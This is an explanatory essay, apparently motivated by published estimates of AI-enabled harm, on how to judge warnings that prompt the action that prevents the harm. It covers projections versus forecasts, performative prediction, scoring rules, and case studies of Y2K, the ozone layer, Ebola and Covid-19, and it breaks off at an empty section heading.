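# Evaluating published estimates of AI-enabled harm that are meant to prevent the harm

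## Why a warning that works can look wrong

Governments, researchers and AI developers publish estimates of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do, such as by helping someone start an epidemic or by removing office jobs. Most of them hope that publishing will lead someone to act. If the action works, the harm doesn't happen and the estimate looks wrong. An estimate is *self-defeating* if publishing it causes the actions that make it untrue. This problem is much older than AI, and it is easiest to see in a case that doesn't involve AI.

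### A flood warning and a dike

In January, hydrologists in a hypothetical town warn that the river has a 60% chance of overflowing the town's dike in spring if the dike stays at its present height. Making the dike one metre higher, they say, would cut the chance to 10%. The council raises the dike, and the town stays dry that spring.

Some residents now say that the hydrologists saved the town, and others say that they wasted its money. For now, the warning counts as right if the river would have flooded the town behind the old dike, and wrong if it would not have. The council could act on the warning or not, so there are four cases.

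| The warning | Behind the old dike, the town would have | The council | What residents see in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and heeded | flooded | raises the dike | dry streets, new dike |
| Right and ignored | flooded | does nothing | a flood |
| Wrong and heeded | stayed dry | raises the dike | dry streets, new dike |
| Wrong and ignored | stayed dry | does nothing | dry streets, old dike |

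When the council does nothing, the river gives the answer. When the council acts, residents see the same dry streets behind the same new dike whether the money saved the town or bought nothing. (There is a 10% chance that the river tops even the new dike. That would settle the argument in the hydrologists' favour, at the town's expense.)

### The terms

The hydrologists' 60% is a *projection*, an estimate of what would happen under stated conditions, however likely those conditions are. Here, the condition is that nobody works on the dike. A *forecast* is an estimate of what its author expects to happen, taking all likely responses into account. If the hydrologists think there is an 80% chance that the council will act, their forecast is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The two figures are consistent. A newspaper that prints the 60% without its condition misreports the projection as a forecast.

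*Mitigation* is any action that lowers the chance or size of a harm. Raising the dike lowers the risk from 60% to 10%, a reduction of 50 percentage points. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the mitigation. Once the dike is higher, nobody can observe what would have happened to the town that spring with the old one. The 60% therefore belongs to an *unobserved branch*, the half of a conditional estimate whose condition was not met.

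Planners also use a *reasonable worst case*, a severe but plausible scenario, to decide how much to prepare rather than to predict what will happen. The town might plan for a flood that displaces 500 people even though the hydrologists put the chance at 1%. The planners want 500 beds for such a flood, although it adds only 0.01 × 500 = 5 people to the expected number displaced.

A 60% chance allows for both outcomes, so "right" and "wrong" are crude words for judging probabilities. One better standard is *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If hydrologists give each of 50 towns a 20% chance of flooding, about 10 should flood if the hydrologists are well calibrated. We can't tell whether they are from a single town.

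The *Brier score* grades a single probability by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. After the dry spring, the 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The 60% forecast would score 0.36 against the same dry spring, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time. But it scores badly because it is a statement about the old dike, graded against what happened behind the new one.

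### The history of the idea

The logician John Venn recognized most of this problem in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, a chapter of his nineteenth-century book *The Logic of Chance*. He pointed out that publishing a prediction about people gives them a new motive, whereas publishing the Nautical Almanack does not move the planets. His example was the prophet Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will fall. The people repent and the city survives. Jonah may foresee the repentance, and may even tell a friend about it, but he cannot announce it to the city, because a city that expects mercy may never repent. Venn noted that a hypothetical statement, one that provides for either alternative, would avoid this problem. The hydrologists gave their council a statement of that kind.

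In a 1928 book, Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, used this problem to argue against economic forecasting as a whole. He claimed that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He compared forecasters and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do, and he thought that adding more people only made the problem worse. He believed that the same problem affected social predictions in general (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

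Publishing a prediction can also help make it come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a solvent bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton used the term only for a belief that starts out false and becomes true because of how people act on it. He warned that the prophet will then cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start. He mentioned the opposite case, in which a prediction prevents what it predicts, only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy".

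In machine learning, a *performative prediction* is one that influences the outcome it predicts, making it either more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. When a model rates a discharged patient as likely to return, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Doctors may also withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because a model gives that patient a high chance of dying, and the patient then dies.

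The formal reply to Morgenstern came from Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and from Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts the same year. They asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true. Let R(p) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes the figure p, so that the figure is correct if p = R(p). If both quantities lie between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the published figure changes slightly, then at least one correct figure must exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof by noting that a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal, where prediction and outcome are equal.

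The flood can serve as a worked case. Suppose now that the hydrologists publish one unconditional figure, and that the chance of the council acting equals whatever they publish. The risk of a flood is then

R(p) = 0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.6 − 0.5p.

If the published forecast is 60%, people's response lowers the risk from 60% to 30%, which makes the forecast wrong. If the published forecast is 40%, the response lowers the risk from 60% to 40%, so the forecast is still accurate after everybody has read it.

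This result is weaker than it seems. To find the 40%, the hydrologists must know R, and so must know how far the council will believe them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls such information requirements stringent and concludes that forecasters may never discover the correct figure even where one exists. Continuity can also fail. Suppose the council raises the dike if the published figure is 50% or more, and otherwise leaves it alone. The true risk is then 60% after any figure below 50% and 10% after any other figure, so no published figure can be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a similar problem for whole economies. Unless the prediction rests on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even where the economy is otherwise well behaved.

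Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids the need for continuity by letting the forecaster vary the published figure at random and learn from the results. Under the council's fixed rule, the hydrologists could publish just under 50% in four years out of five and exactly 50% in the fifth. Floods would follow in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of years, so the figures would match events on average, but the town would have only a low dike in four years out of five. Perdomo proves more generally that predictions can pass very demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, and that a forecaster who seeks only to match events gives up the chance to steer them toward better outcomes. His method also needs many rounds of publishing and observing, which are not possible with a warning about a single catastrophe.

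### Two ways to misjudge a quiet spring

A resident who sees dry streets and concludes that the hydrologists raised a false alarm is treating a projection as a forecast. A council that makes the same mistake whenever a projected flood doesn't happen will refuse to pay for the next dike. Writers on disasters call this the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation limits the damage and the limited damage then makes the preparation look needless.

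The opposite error is to treat every warning that did not come true as a success. Merton's prophet cited the bank's collapse as proof that he was right. An incompetent hydrologist can cite the absence of a flood in the same way, every year, as long as the council keeps building flood defences. Palacio-Vera notes that self-fulfilling expectations may confirm a false prediction and self-defeating ones may refute a correct one, so the outcome alone is a poor test of either prediction.

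We can calculate how weak a dry spring is as evidence about the town's hydrologists. Suppose a resident thinks, before the spring, that the hydrologists are equally likely to be competent or alarmist. If they are competent, their figures are right, and the chance of a flood is 60% behind the old dike and 10% behind the new one. If they are alarmist, the true chances are 5% and 1%. After a dry spring behind the new dike, the resident should put the chance that they are competent at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or 48%, barely below the initial 50%. If the council had done nothing, the same dry spring would have lowered it to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or 30%. A dry spring after mitigation is therefore almost no evidence for either "false alarm" or "success".

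A river gauge may provide better evidence. If it shows that the water rose above the top of the old dike, the resident's confidence in the hydrologists should rise to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. If the water peaked lower, that confidence should fall to 30%, just as it would if nobody had built anything. The gauge shows what would have happened without the construction because a dike keeps water out of the town without changing how much comes down the river.

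Some mitigations change the thing being measured. If the council had built a reservoir upstream, the gauge would measure a river that the reservoir had already lowered. Follow-up care arranged by the hospital likewise changes the patient, so nobody can observe how that patient would have done without it. The hospital can at least look at similar patients who received no extra care. Anyone who claims that a warning succeeded similarly needs some evidence that the danger was there and a reason to think that the action was big enough to stop it.

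### Severe in public, cautious in print

In the worked case with the single published figure, a more alarming figure makes the town safer. If the hydrologists publish the accurate figure, 40%, the risk of a flood is 40%. If they announced that a flood was certain, the council would certainly act and the risk would fall to 10%. The town would then very probably stay dry, which would make their forecast wrong. Anyone who warns in order to prevent harm faces some version of this temptation to exaggerate.

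The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* says, without offering data, that climate scientists are often more conservative in papers than in popular media. It suggests they fear that a forecast that already assumes society will respond might calm the worries that drive the response.

There is a good case for speaking this way. A council deciding whether to build needs to know the risk of a flood if it does not, which is 60%. The 20% forecast is accurate only because the hydrologists expect the council to act. If the lower figure reassured the council into doing nothing, the risk would be 60% again. The dike would also cost much less than a flood. If the dike costs 1 million and a flood would cost the town 20 million, building it saves 0.5 × 20 = 10 million on average, so it would still pay for itself if the hydrologists had overstated the benefit fivefold.

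One argument against warning that "the town will flood" is that the statement omits its condition, so people will take it for a forecast. They cannot tell how much of the alarm rests on evidence and how much is meant to persuade, and once they suspect persuasion, they will discount the next figure, even if it is honest. A council that can fund only one project also has to compare the flood warning with, say, a warning about a bridge, and it will choose badly if only one set of engineers has exaggerated. If the council builds a dike, a dry spring afterward won't show whether the flood warning was exaggerated. Even a projection that states its condition can mislead if the condition is far-fetched. The same essay cites Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much societies adapt to a danger, and suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk arises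 because people assume different amounts of safety work and regulation without saying so.

Philosophers of modelling have a parallel dispute about predictions that influence events. Fybish and Susnjak report that Khosrowi describes two positions and accepts neither. One is to welcome the influence, which may let values shape a model until nobody trusts it. The other is to model people's responses and correct for them, which may lose the good that the influence could do.

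For warnings, most of this conflict comes from leaving out the condition. The argument for severity justifies putting the 60% first, because the warning is meant to prevent inaction, but it does not justify presenting the 60% as what will happen. The essay on catastrophic risks recommends stating the risk both without a response and with one, as Venn's hypothetical statement would have done for Jonah. The hydrologists' warning can be nearly as alarming and still be accurate if they add "unless the council raises the dike".

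## How to score an estimate when only one outcome can be observed

The hydrologists gave their council two flood probabilities, 60% with the old dike and 10% with the new one, but the council could observe the outcome for only one of them that spring. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work out what it means for such a pair to be correct, and whether a scoring formula can reward a forecaster for getting both estimates right. Ordinary formulas can't, so anyone judging a warning needs other evidence about the estimate that couldn't be tested.

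### What counts as a correct forecast

Boeken and colleagues define a forecast as correct if it equals the distribution of outcomes that results from publishing it. They write this as F = P(Y | do(F)), where F is the forecast, Y is the outcome and do(F) is the act of publishing F. This restates Grunberg and Modigliani's requirement, p = R(p), in causal terms.

Their deliberately crude Covid-19 example works like the example of the council that raises the dike only if the published figure is 50% or more. If the forecaster gives more than a 50% chance of many infections, policymakers order social distancing, which always prevents the wave. Otherwise they do nothing and the wave always comes, so again no single figure can be correct.

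The forecaster could instead publish two figures: 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The policymakers would choose distancing because its figure is lower, and they would see few infections. Both figures would be correct whether or not the policymakers acted. Climate scientists also publish separate figures when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

The pair works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition, a requirement Boeken and colleagues call *forecast-invariance*. Once we know whether the policymakers ordered distancing, knowing what the forecaster published should tell us nothing more about infections. Suppose the headline "100%" frightens people into staying at home before any order. The chance of a wave without an order might then be 70%. If the forecaster published 70%, fewer people would be frightened and the chance would rise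 again. This half of the pair then has the original problem, that publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if publication can affect the outcome in any way other than through the condition, a correct pair is not guaranteed to exist.

The forecaster can close such a route by widening the condition, for example to "if neither the government nor the public reduces contact". The question then has a correct answer again, but the condition is less likely to be met, and it is harder to tell afterwards whether it was. Boeken and colleagues admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

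A pair can also be right in only one half. It is *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that still has some chance of happening after publication, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions that have no chance. In the Covid-19 example, policymakers who read the pair are certain to order distancing. If a forecaster published 60% and 0% instead, they would still order distancing, and infections would be just as low. That pair is observationally correct but wrong about the wave that distancing prevented. If policymakers were as likely to act as not, both halves would count as observable, although we would still see only one of them in any one epidemic.

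### Why exaggeration costs nothing

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can't improve their expected score by publishing something other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other figure makes it worse. The Brier score is strictly proper for ordinary events such as rain. If a forecaster believes q and publishes p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when p = q. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster can't change how unpredictable rain is, so reporting honestly gives them the best expected score.

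Suppose a forecaster believes a harm has a 40% chance without mitigation and a 5% chance with it, but publishes 90% and 5%. The government mitigates, so only the 5% estimate can be scored. Its Brier score is 0.0025 if the harm doesn't occur and 0.9025 if it does, and the expected score is 0.0475 if the true chance is 5%. An honest forecaster who published 40% and 5% would get the same score, so the scoring doesn't penalize the extra 50 percentage points as long as the government mitigates.

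Exaggerating the risk can even improve a forecaster's expected score, where lower is better. If the government mitigates only when the published risk is above 50%, the honest pair leads to inaction, and the honest 40% has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk to above 50% gets the mitigation and an expected score of 0.0475, because a mitigated risk is easier to predict.

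The lie in this example may do some good, but Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that such a lie can also do harm. In a version of their example, a manager can fund project A, which has a 50% chance of success, or project B, which has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster gets A funded and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that A has only a 20% chance gets B funded and expects a better score of 0.19. The manager funds the worse project, and the lie about A is never tested because A is never carried out.

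Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that evaluators want a symmetric rule because they then don't have to write down how much they value every possible outcome.

Boeken and colleagues also consider decision makers who may respond to the forecast in any way, whether by a fixed rule or partly at random. The forecaster may then gain by lying even about the risk under the option that is chosen. Suppose a minister refuses to fund mitigation if the forecast says it will bring the risk below 10%, because she distrusts such promises. An honest forecast of 40% without mitigation and 5% with it leads to inaction and an expected score of 0.24. If the forecaster instead publishes 40% and 10%, the minister funds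 mitigation, the true risk is 5%, and the expected score improves to 0.05. Boeken and colleagues prove that practically any ordinary scoring rule fails for some decision maker of this sort.

Ranking forecasters against one another doesn't solve the problem either. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can match or beat every rival when all of them are scored on the outcomes that followed from that forecaster's predictions. That forecaster may still do no better than the worst rival when each is scored on the outcomes its own predictions would have produced.

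### Leaving some cases to chance

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) showed how to reward honest estimates of what would happen under each option. The decision maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and the evaluator divides each score by the probability of the option chosen. With many similar cases, this amounts to leaving a small random share of them unmitigated and weighting their scores by the inverse of that share.

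Suppose the same harm threatens many separate towns, and a lottery leaves 10% of them without mitigation. In those towns, the claim of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49, while the honest 40% has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. The exaggerated claim now scores worse, and because each of these towns counts ten times, good scores from the mitigated towns can't make up for it.

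The weights matter because an alarming forecast can reduce the number of towns that test it. Suppose the government leaves half the towns unmitigated when the forecaster honestly publishes 40%, but only a tenth when the forecaster exaggerates and publishes 90%. Without weights, the honest forecaster expects an average score of 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.14, and the exaggerator expects a better (lower) score of 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.0475 = 0.09. Dividing each town's score by the share of towns in its group, mitigated or unmitigated, cancels the shares. The honest forecaster then expects 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.29, and the exaggerator expects 0.49 + 0.0475 = 0.54.

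Chen and colleagues also prove that honest reporting can't be the uniquely best strategy if any option has no chance of being chosen. A very small chance satisfies the theorem, but it makes a poor test. If each town has a 1% chance of being left unmitigated, each unmitigated town counts a hundred times, so a single unlucky outcome can outweigh all the others. With 20 towns, there is an 82% chance that the lottery leaves none unmitigated. If the scores are payments, the most the decision maker could lose grows without limit as the chance of leaving a town unmitigated shrinks.

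For serious harm, this remedy is seldom possible or ethical. Some harms threaten everybody at once, so the lottery would have to decide whether anyone acts. If an epidemic would kill a million people, with the same chances of 40% and 5%, a 1% chance of deliberately doing nothing would cause 0.01 × 0.35 × 1,000,000 = 3,500 more deaths on average. No government would go through with it, and forecasters would know that. Chen and colleagues concede that such a lottery is "simply not credible behavior" even in a far milder case, where a manager must risk hiring the slower of two software developers. Hudson adds that decision makers may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and the weights depend on those.

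Where the harm does threaten separate places, withholding mitigation from some of them exposes people there to danger for the sake of a measurement, and they may not have agreed to it. A lottery is much easier to justify when there isn't enough mitigation for every place. If a country has vaccine for only half its districts in the first month, drawing lots is a fair way to share it, and it also allows a comparison between districts with and without the vaccine.

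### Rewarding forecasters differently

Other proposals change what the forecaster gains from the decision, without changing the decision itself. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) suggests asking one expert to recommend an action and paying the expert based on the outcome. For a broad class of preferences, the expert then does best by recommending the action that the decision maker would prefer. The decision maker no longer has to act at random, but gets no estimate of the risk.

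Boeken and colleagues combine such a payment with a small bonus for accuracy about the action taken. This stops the forecaster from steering the government towards an easily predicted but worse option. It does not deter exaggeration when the government would have mitigated at 40% anyway, because the action and the payment stay the same. The payment must also count the cost of mitigation, because a forecaster whose pay falls only when harm occurs has an incentive to frighten the government into acting.

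Hudson has two forecasters compete, each receiving their own score minus the other's. An outcome that is easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by steering towards it. This gives them good reason to be honest about the action taken, but only weak reason to be honest about the action not taken. A rival can exploit a very large lie about that action, but smaller ones go unpunished. The main proofs also assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

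Evaluators can also inspect the forecaster instead of the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee, with a penalty if an audit finds misreporting. The fee has to be flat because adding the penalty to an ordinary proper score reduces manipulation without removing it. In the exaggeration example, an internal memo that gives the risk as 40% would be enough to show misreporting. But Chan assumes that auditors are more likely to catch larger misstatements, and acknowledges that this requires some knowledge of the true probability. An audit also tests only honesty, so a forecaster who sincerely believes the 90% estimate will pass.

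### Comparing places that acted with places that didn't

None of these schemes shows what would have happened without mitigation. The closest natural substitute for random assignment is a comparison with places that acted late or not at all. To use their outcomes in place of the unobserved one, we have to assume that they faced the same threat as the places that acted, and that action elsewhere neither reduced nor increased the harm they suffered.

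The assumption of an equal threat usually fails, because people act mainly where the threat is greatest. Suppose there are 50 high-danger towns, each with a 60% chance of harm that mitigation cuts to 30%, and 50 low-danger towns, each with a 10% chance that mitigation cuts to 5%. Forty of the high-danger towns mitigate, and so do ten of the low-danger towns.

| | Towns | Expected number harmed | Share harmed |
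|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | 40 high-danger, 10 low-danger | 40 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.05 = 12.5 | 25% |
| Not mitigated | 10 high-danger, 40 low-danger | 10 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.10 = 10 | 20% |

Mitigation halves the risk in every town, but 25% of the mitigated towns are harmed, compared with 20% of the others. "Harm given mitigation" is therefore 25%, although only 17.5% of the 100 towns would be harmed if all of them mitigated, and 35% if none did. A forecaster who published 25% and 20% would be right about both groups, but a council that used those figures to decide whether to mitigate would choose not to improve its dike.

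Statisticians call this *confounding*, which means that a hidden or ignored factor, here the level of danger, affects both the action and the outcome. When Boeken and colleagues analyse forecasts as advice to a decision maker, they assume no confounding, so that the chance of harm where people mitigate equals the chance of harm if everyone mitigated. Comparing high-danger towns only with other high-danger towns solves the problem in this example, but it can't remove differences that nobody measured.

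The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, provides a weak comparison of this kind. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that these programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics of the spending point out that little went wrong either in Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had reportedly prepared much less.

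That would be good evidence of a false alarm if the countries had been alike and had worked separately. But countries that depended less on old computer systems had less reason to spend. They could also buy software and equipment that manufacturers had already repaired for customers elsewhere, so one country's spending protected another. The comparison casts doubt on the most extreme warnings and suggests that some of the spending bought little, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. The fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

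### Checking part of the estimate

An estimate of harm usually depends on a chain of steps, and mitigation may leave some of them unaffected. Suppose a forecaster gets 40% by multiplying an 80% chance that a disease enters the country by a 50% chance that it then spreads widely among unvaccinated people. If people are vaccinated, an evaluator can't observe the second step but can still observe the first and score the 80%. The river gauge was a check of this kind. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on rewarding advice, lists proxy outcomes and outcomes that occur before the decision among the ways around Othman and Sandholm's result. This approach assumes that the mitigation did not affect the step and that the step leads to the harm as often as the forecaster claimed. The disease's arrival would support the 80% estimate but would not test the 50%.

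An evaluator can also score forecasts over short horizons, in which new mitigation has no time to work. Boeken and colleagues cite Bracher and colleagues (2021), who kept the horizon short for this reason in a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland. An order to close schools today does little to change next week's hospital admissions, because many of next week's patients have already caught the virus. This approach assumes that a forecaster who does well over one week also deserves trust over six months, when the choice of policy matters most. For longer epidemic scenarios, evaluators also have to check how closely real events matched the conditions each scenario assumed.

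Near misses are events in which the harm began but something stopped it late, such as two aircraft passing dangerously close. Suppose there has been one collision for every 20 near misses in the past. If controllers then report eight near misses in a year, we might expect 0.4 collisions, even if none happened. This works only if the old ratio still holds. A new warning system on the aircraft could prevent collisions without changing the number of near misses. An alarming forecast can also lead people to look harder and report more near misses, and the rising count then seems to confirm the forecast even if the danger hasn't changed.

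### Modelling the world that didn't happen

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy it, and governments agreed to limit these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. There is only one atmosphere, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Researchers simulated that outcome in "world avoided" studies to find out what the treaty prevented.

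In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated the atmosphere's chemistry, radiation and winds, assuming that production of CFCs and similar gases grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Scientists have measured an actual loss of a few per cent.

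A simulation can be wrong if its model is wrong, and a forecaster who exaggerated in the warning could exaggerate again in the model. The ozone case is strong because scientists could check much of the model against observations. Chemists measured in the laboratory how chlorine breaks down ozone. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, before the treaty existed, so the harm had already begun. In 1987, measurements from research aircraft inside the hole showed that a reactive form of chlorine rose sharply where ozone fell. The treaty reduced emissions of ozone-depleting gases without changing the chemistry, so measurements from the world with the treaty still apply to the world without it.

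The 3% growth rate is more doubtful, because it depends on how people would have behaved. Without a treaty, some governments and companies might have cut CFCs anyway once skin cancers began to rise, so assuming that growth would continue until 2065 may be an example of sleepwalk bias. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield et al., 2015) depends less on that assumption because it stops much earlier. Using the actual weather of those years, it found that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

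## Epidemic projections: Ebola in 2014 and Covid-19

Epidemiologists have checked their projections more thoroughly than most others who publish estimates to prevent harm, because epidemics recur and health agencies count cases every week. Their two best-known warnings, about Ebola in 2014 and Covid-19 in 2020, both projected very large numbers of cases or deaths if nobody responded.

### Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone

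By the end of August 2014, West African countries had reported 3,685 cases of Ebola, and cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, published that September by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), projected about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. The team thought the true number of cases might be 2.5 times the reported number, which raised the projection to 1.4 million. Both figures assumed no further interventions and no change in community behaviour, such as safer burials.

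The model is simple enough to follow by hand. A patient is infectious for six days. Each day, the patient infects 0.3 people if at home without isolation, 0.03 if at home with precautions, and 0.02 if in a treatment unit. In Liberia that August, the shares of patients in these settings were 82%, 8% and 10%, so the average patient infected

6 × (0.82 × 0.3 + 0.08 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.02) = 1.5 others,

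and the epidemic grew. The team also projected what would happen if 45% of patients were at home with precautions and 25% were in treatment units by late December. The same sum then gives 0.65, and the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. Delay would be expensive. If the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day, and if it began a month later, at 4,178. The team added that the higher projections would become very unlikely as promised aid arrived, but put no probability on this.

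CDC's *Questions and Answers* for the public stated the condition at the start of the sentence that gave the 1.4 million figure. Sheridan (2014) called the figure a worst-case scenario in the first sentence, but the headline, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, included no condition. Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic* reported both the best and the worst case. "Worst case" was a loose description, since CDC had extended the current trend without considering how much faster the disease might spread.

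CDC staff later wrote in *Ebola in West Africa* that the projection was key to speeding up the global response. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015. In January 2015, CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* compared the original projection with the case count.

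| | Projected for 27 December 2014 without further action | Reported by that date |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* gives the final toll for the whole epidemic as 28,610 reported infections and 11,308 deaths.

We can test Sierra Leone's figure without knowing the counterfactual. If aid and caution only ever reduce cases, an unmitigated projection should be higher than the actual count, but CDC projected 7,600 reported cases and the country reported 9,409. Better reporting may explain the difference. CDC had by then cut its correction for missed cases in Sierra Leone from 2.5 to 2, which gives 7,600 × 2.5 = 19,000 projected cases and 9,409 × 2 = 18,800 estimated ones. Even so, after months of extra effort, the country had about as many cases as CDC had projected without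 it. Either the projection was too low or the effort had achieved little by December.

In Liberia, the projection was 28 times the reported count. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier figures showed what could happen if nothing were done, and that people had since built treatment units, handed out home care kits and changed their behaviour. But foreign aid came too late to explain why growth stopped, because weekly cases in Liberia peaked at about 600 in mid-September, before CDC released its projection. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the 11 treatment units the US military built there had treated only 28 Ebola patients. Aid may still have hastened the decline. Meltzer and colleagues' retrospective cites an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October, although CDC's own modellers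 produced that figure.

Fear of the disease probably helped slow the epidemic. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* fitted a model to early cases in one Liberian county and added the treatment beds that actually opened, but assumed no change in behaviour. Half of the simulations gave at least 13,411 cases by 1 November, far more than occurred. The model fitted well only when the researchers let awareness of Ebola rise gradually. Adding a parameter usually improves a model's fit, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* considers another explanation, uneven exposure. If a few people, such as those who nurse the sick, have most of the risky contact, the virus reaches them early and then spreads more slowly, even though most of the population has never had it.

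Other projections were too high, as CDC's was. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) found that 18 of 22 models that assumed no further response overestimated future cases. The error grew by 29% with each extra week of lead time, and it was 90% lower in models that restrained growth in some way.

The projection of 1.4 million cases explicitly excluded changes in behaviour, so a change in behaviour can't refute it. But the exclusion makes the figure a poor baseline for a donor, who needs to know what would happen without the aid, because people in Liberia would become afraid of Ebola and change their behaviour even if no aid came.

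### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9. It projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no control measures and people didn't change their behaviour, which the report called unlikely. The modellers assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of infected people would die. In the model, 81% of the population caught the virus. For Great Britain's 65 million people, that gives roughly 65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 = 470,000 deaths, close to the 510,000 from the more detailed model.

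The report also estimated deaths under two levels of response. If people with symptoms stayed at home, their households quarantined and the elderly reduced their contacts, there would still be about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States. With measures strict enough to make infections fall, British deaths over two years would range from under 10,000 to roughly 100,000, depending on which measures the government chose and how early it started them.

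The British government ordered a lockdown a week later. By the end of August 2020, about 57,000 death certificates in the United Kingdom mentioned Covid-19, and the United States had counted about 180,000 deaths. After two years, the British total was roughly 190,000, and the American total passed one million in May 2022. The American total is close to the report's 1.1 to 1.2 million mostly by coincidence. Report 9 described a single wave of the original virus, whereas Americans died in several waves, from several variants, and many died after vaccines arrived.

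The New York Times reported the next day that uncontrolled spread could cause as many as 510,000 deaths in Britain, but omitted the assumption that people would not change their behaviour on their own. Politicians and critics then misused the figures in both of the ways the flood example illustrated. On 29 March, President Trump cited the 2.2 million figure and said that holding deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean "a very good job", which credits policy with the entire difference. Around the same time, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths might stay below 20,000, and some commentators said he had abandoned his estimate. He replied that the lower number assumed the lockdown. The British government had similar trouble that October with a chart showing up to 4,000 deaths a day.

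The fatality rate in the unmitigated projection can be checked against data from New York City. The city had about 24,000 more deaths than usual between mid-March and early May 2020, or 0.3% of its population, while antibody surveys suggested that only about a fifth of residents had caught the virus. That implies that more than 1% of infected people died, so the report's estimate of 0.9% was not alarmist. The projection that 81% of people would catch the virus has no such support, because it assumes that people would carry on as normal while hospitals filled up.

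### The Scenario Modeling Hub

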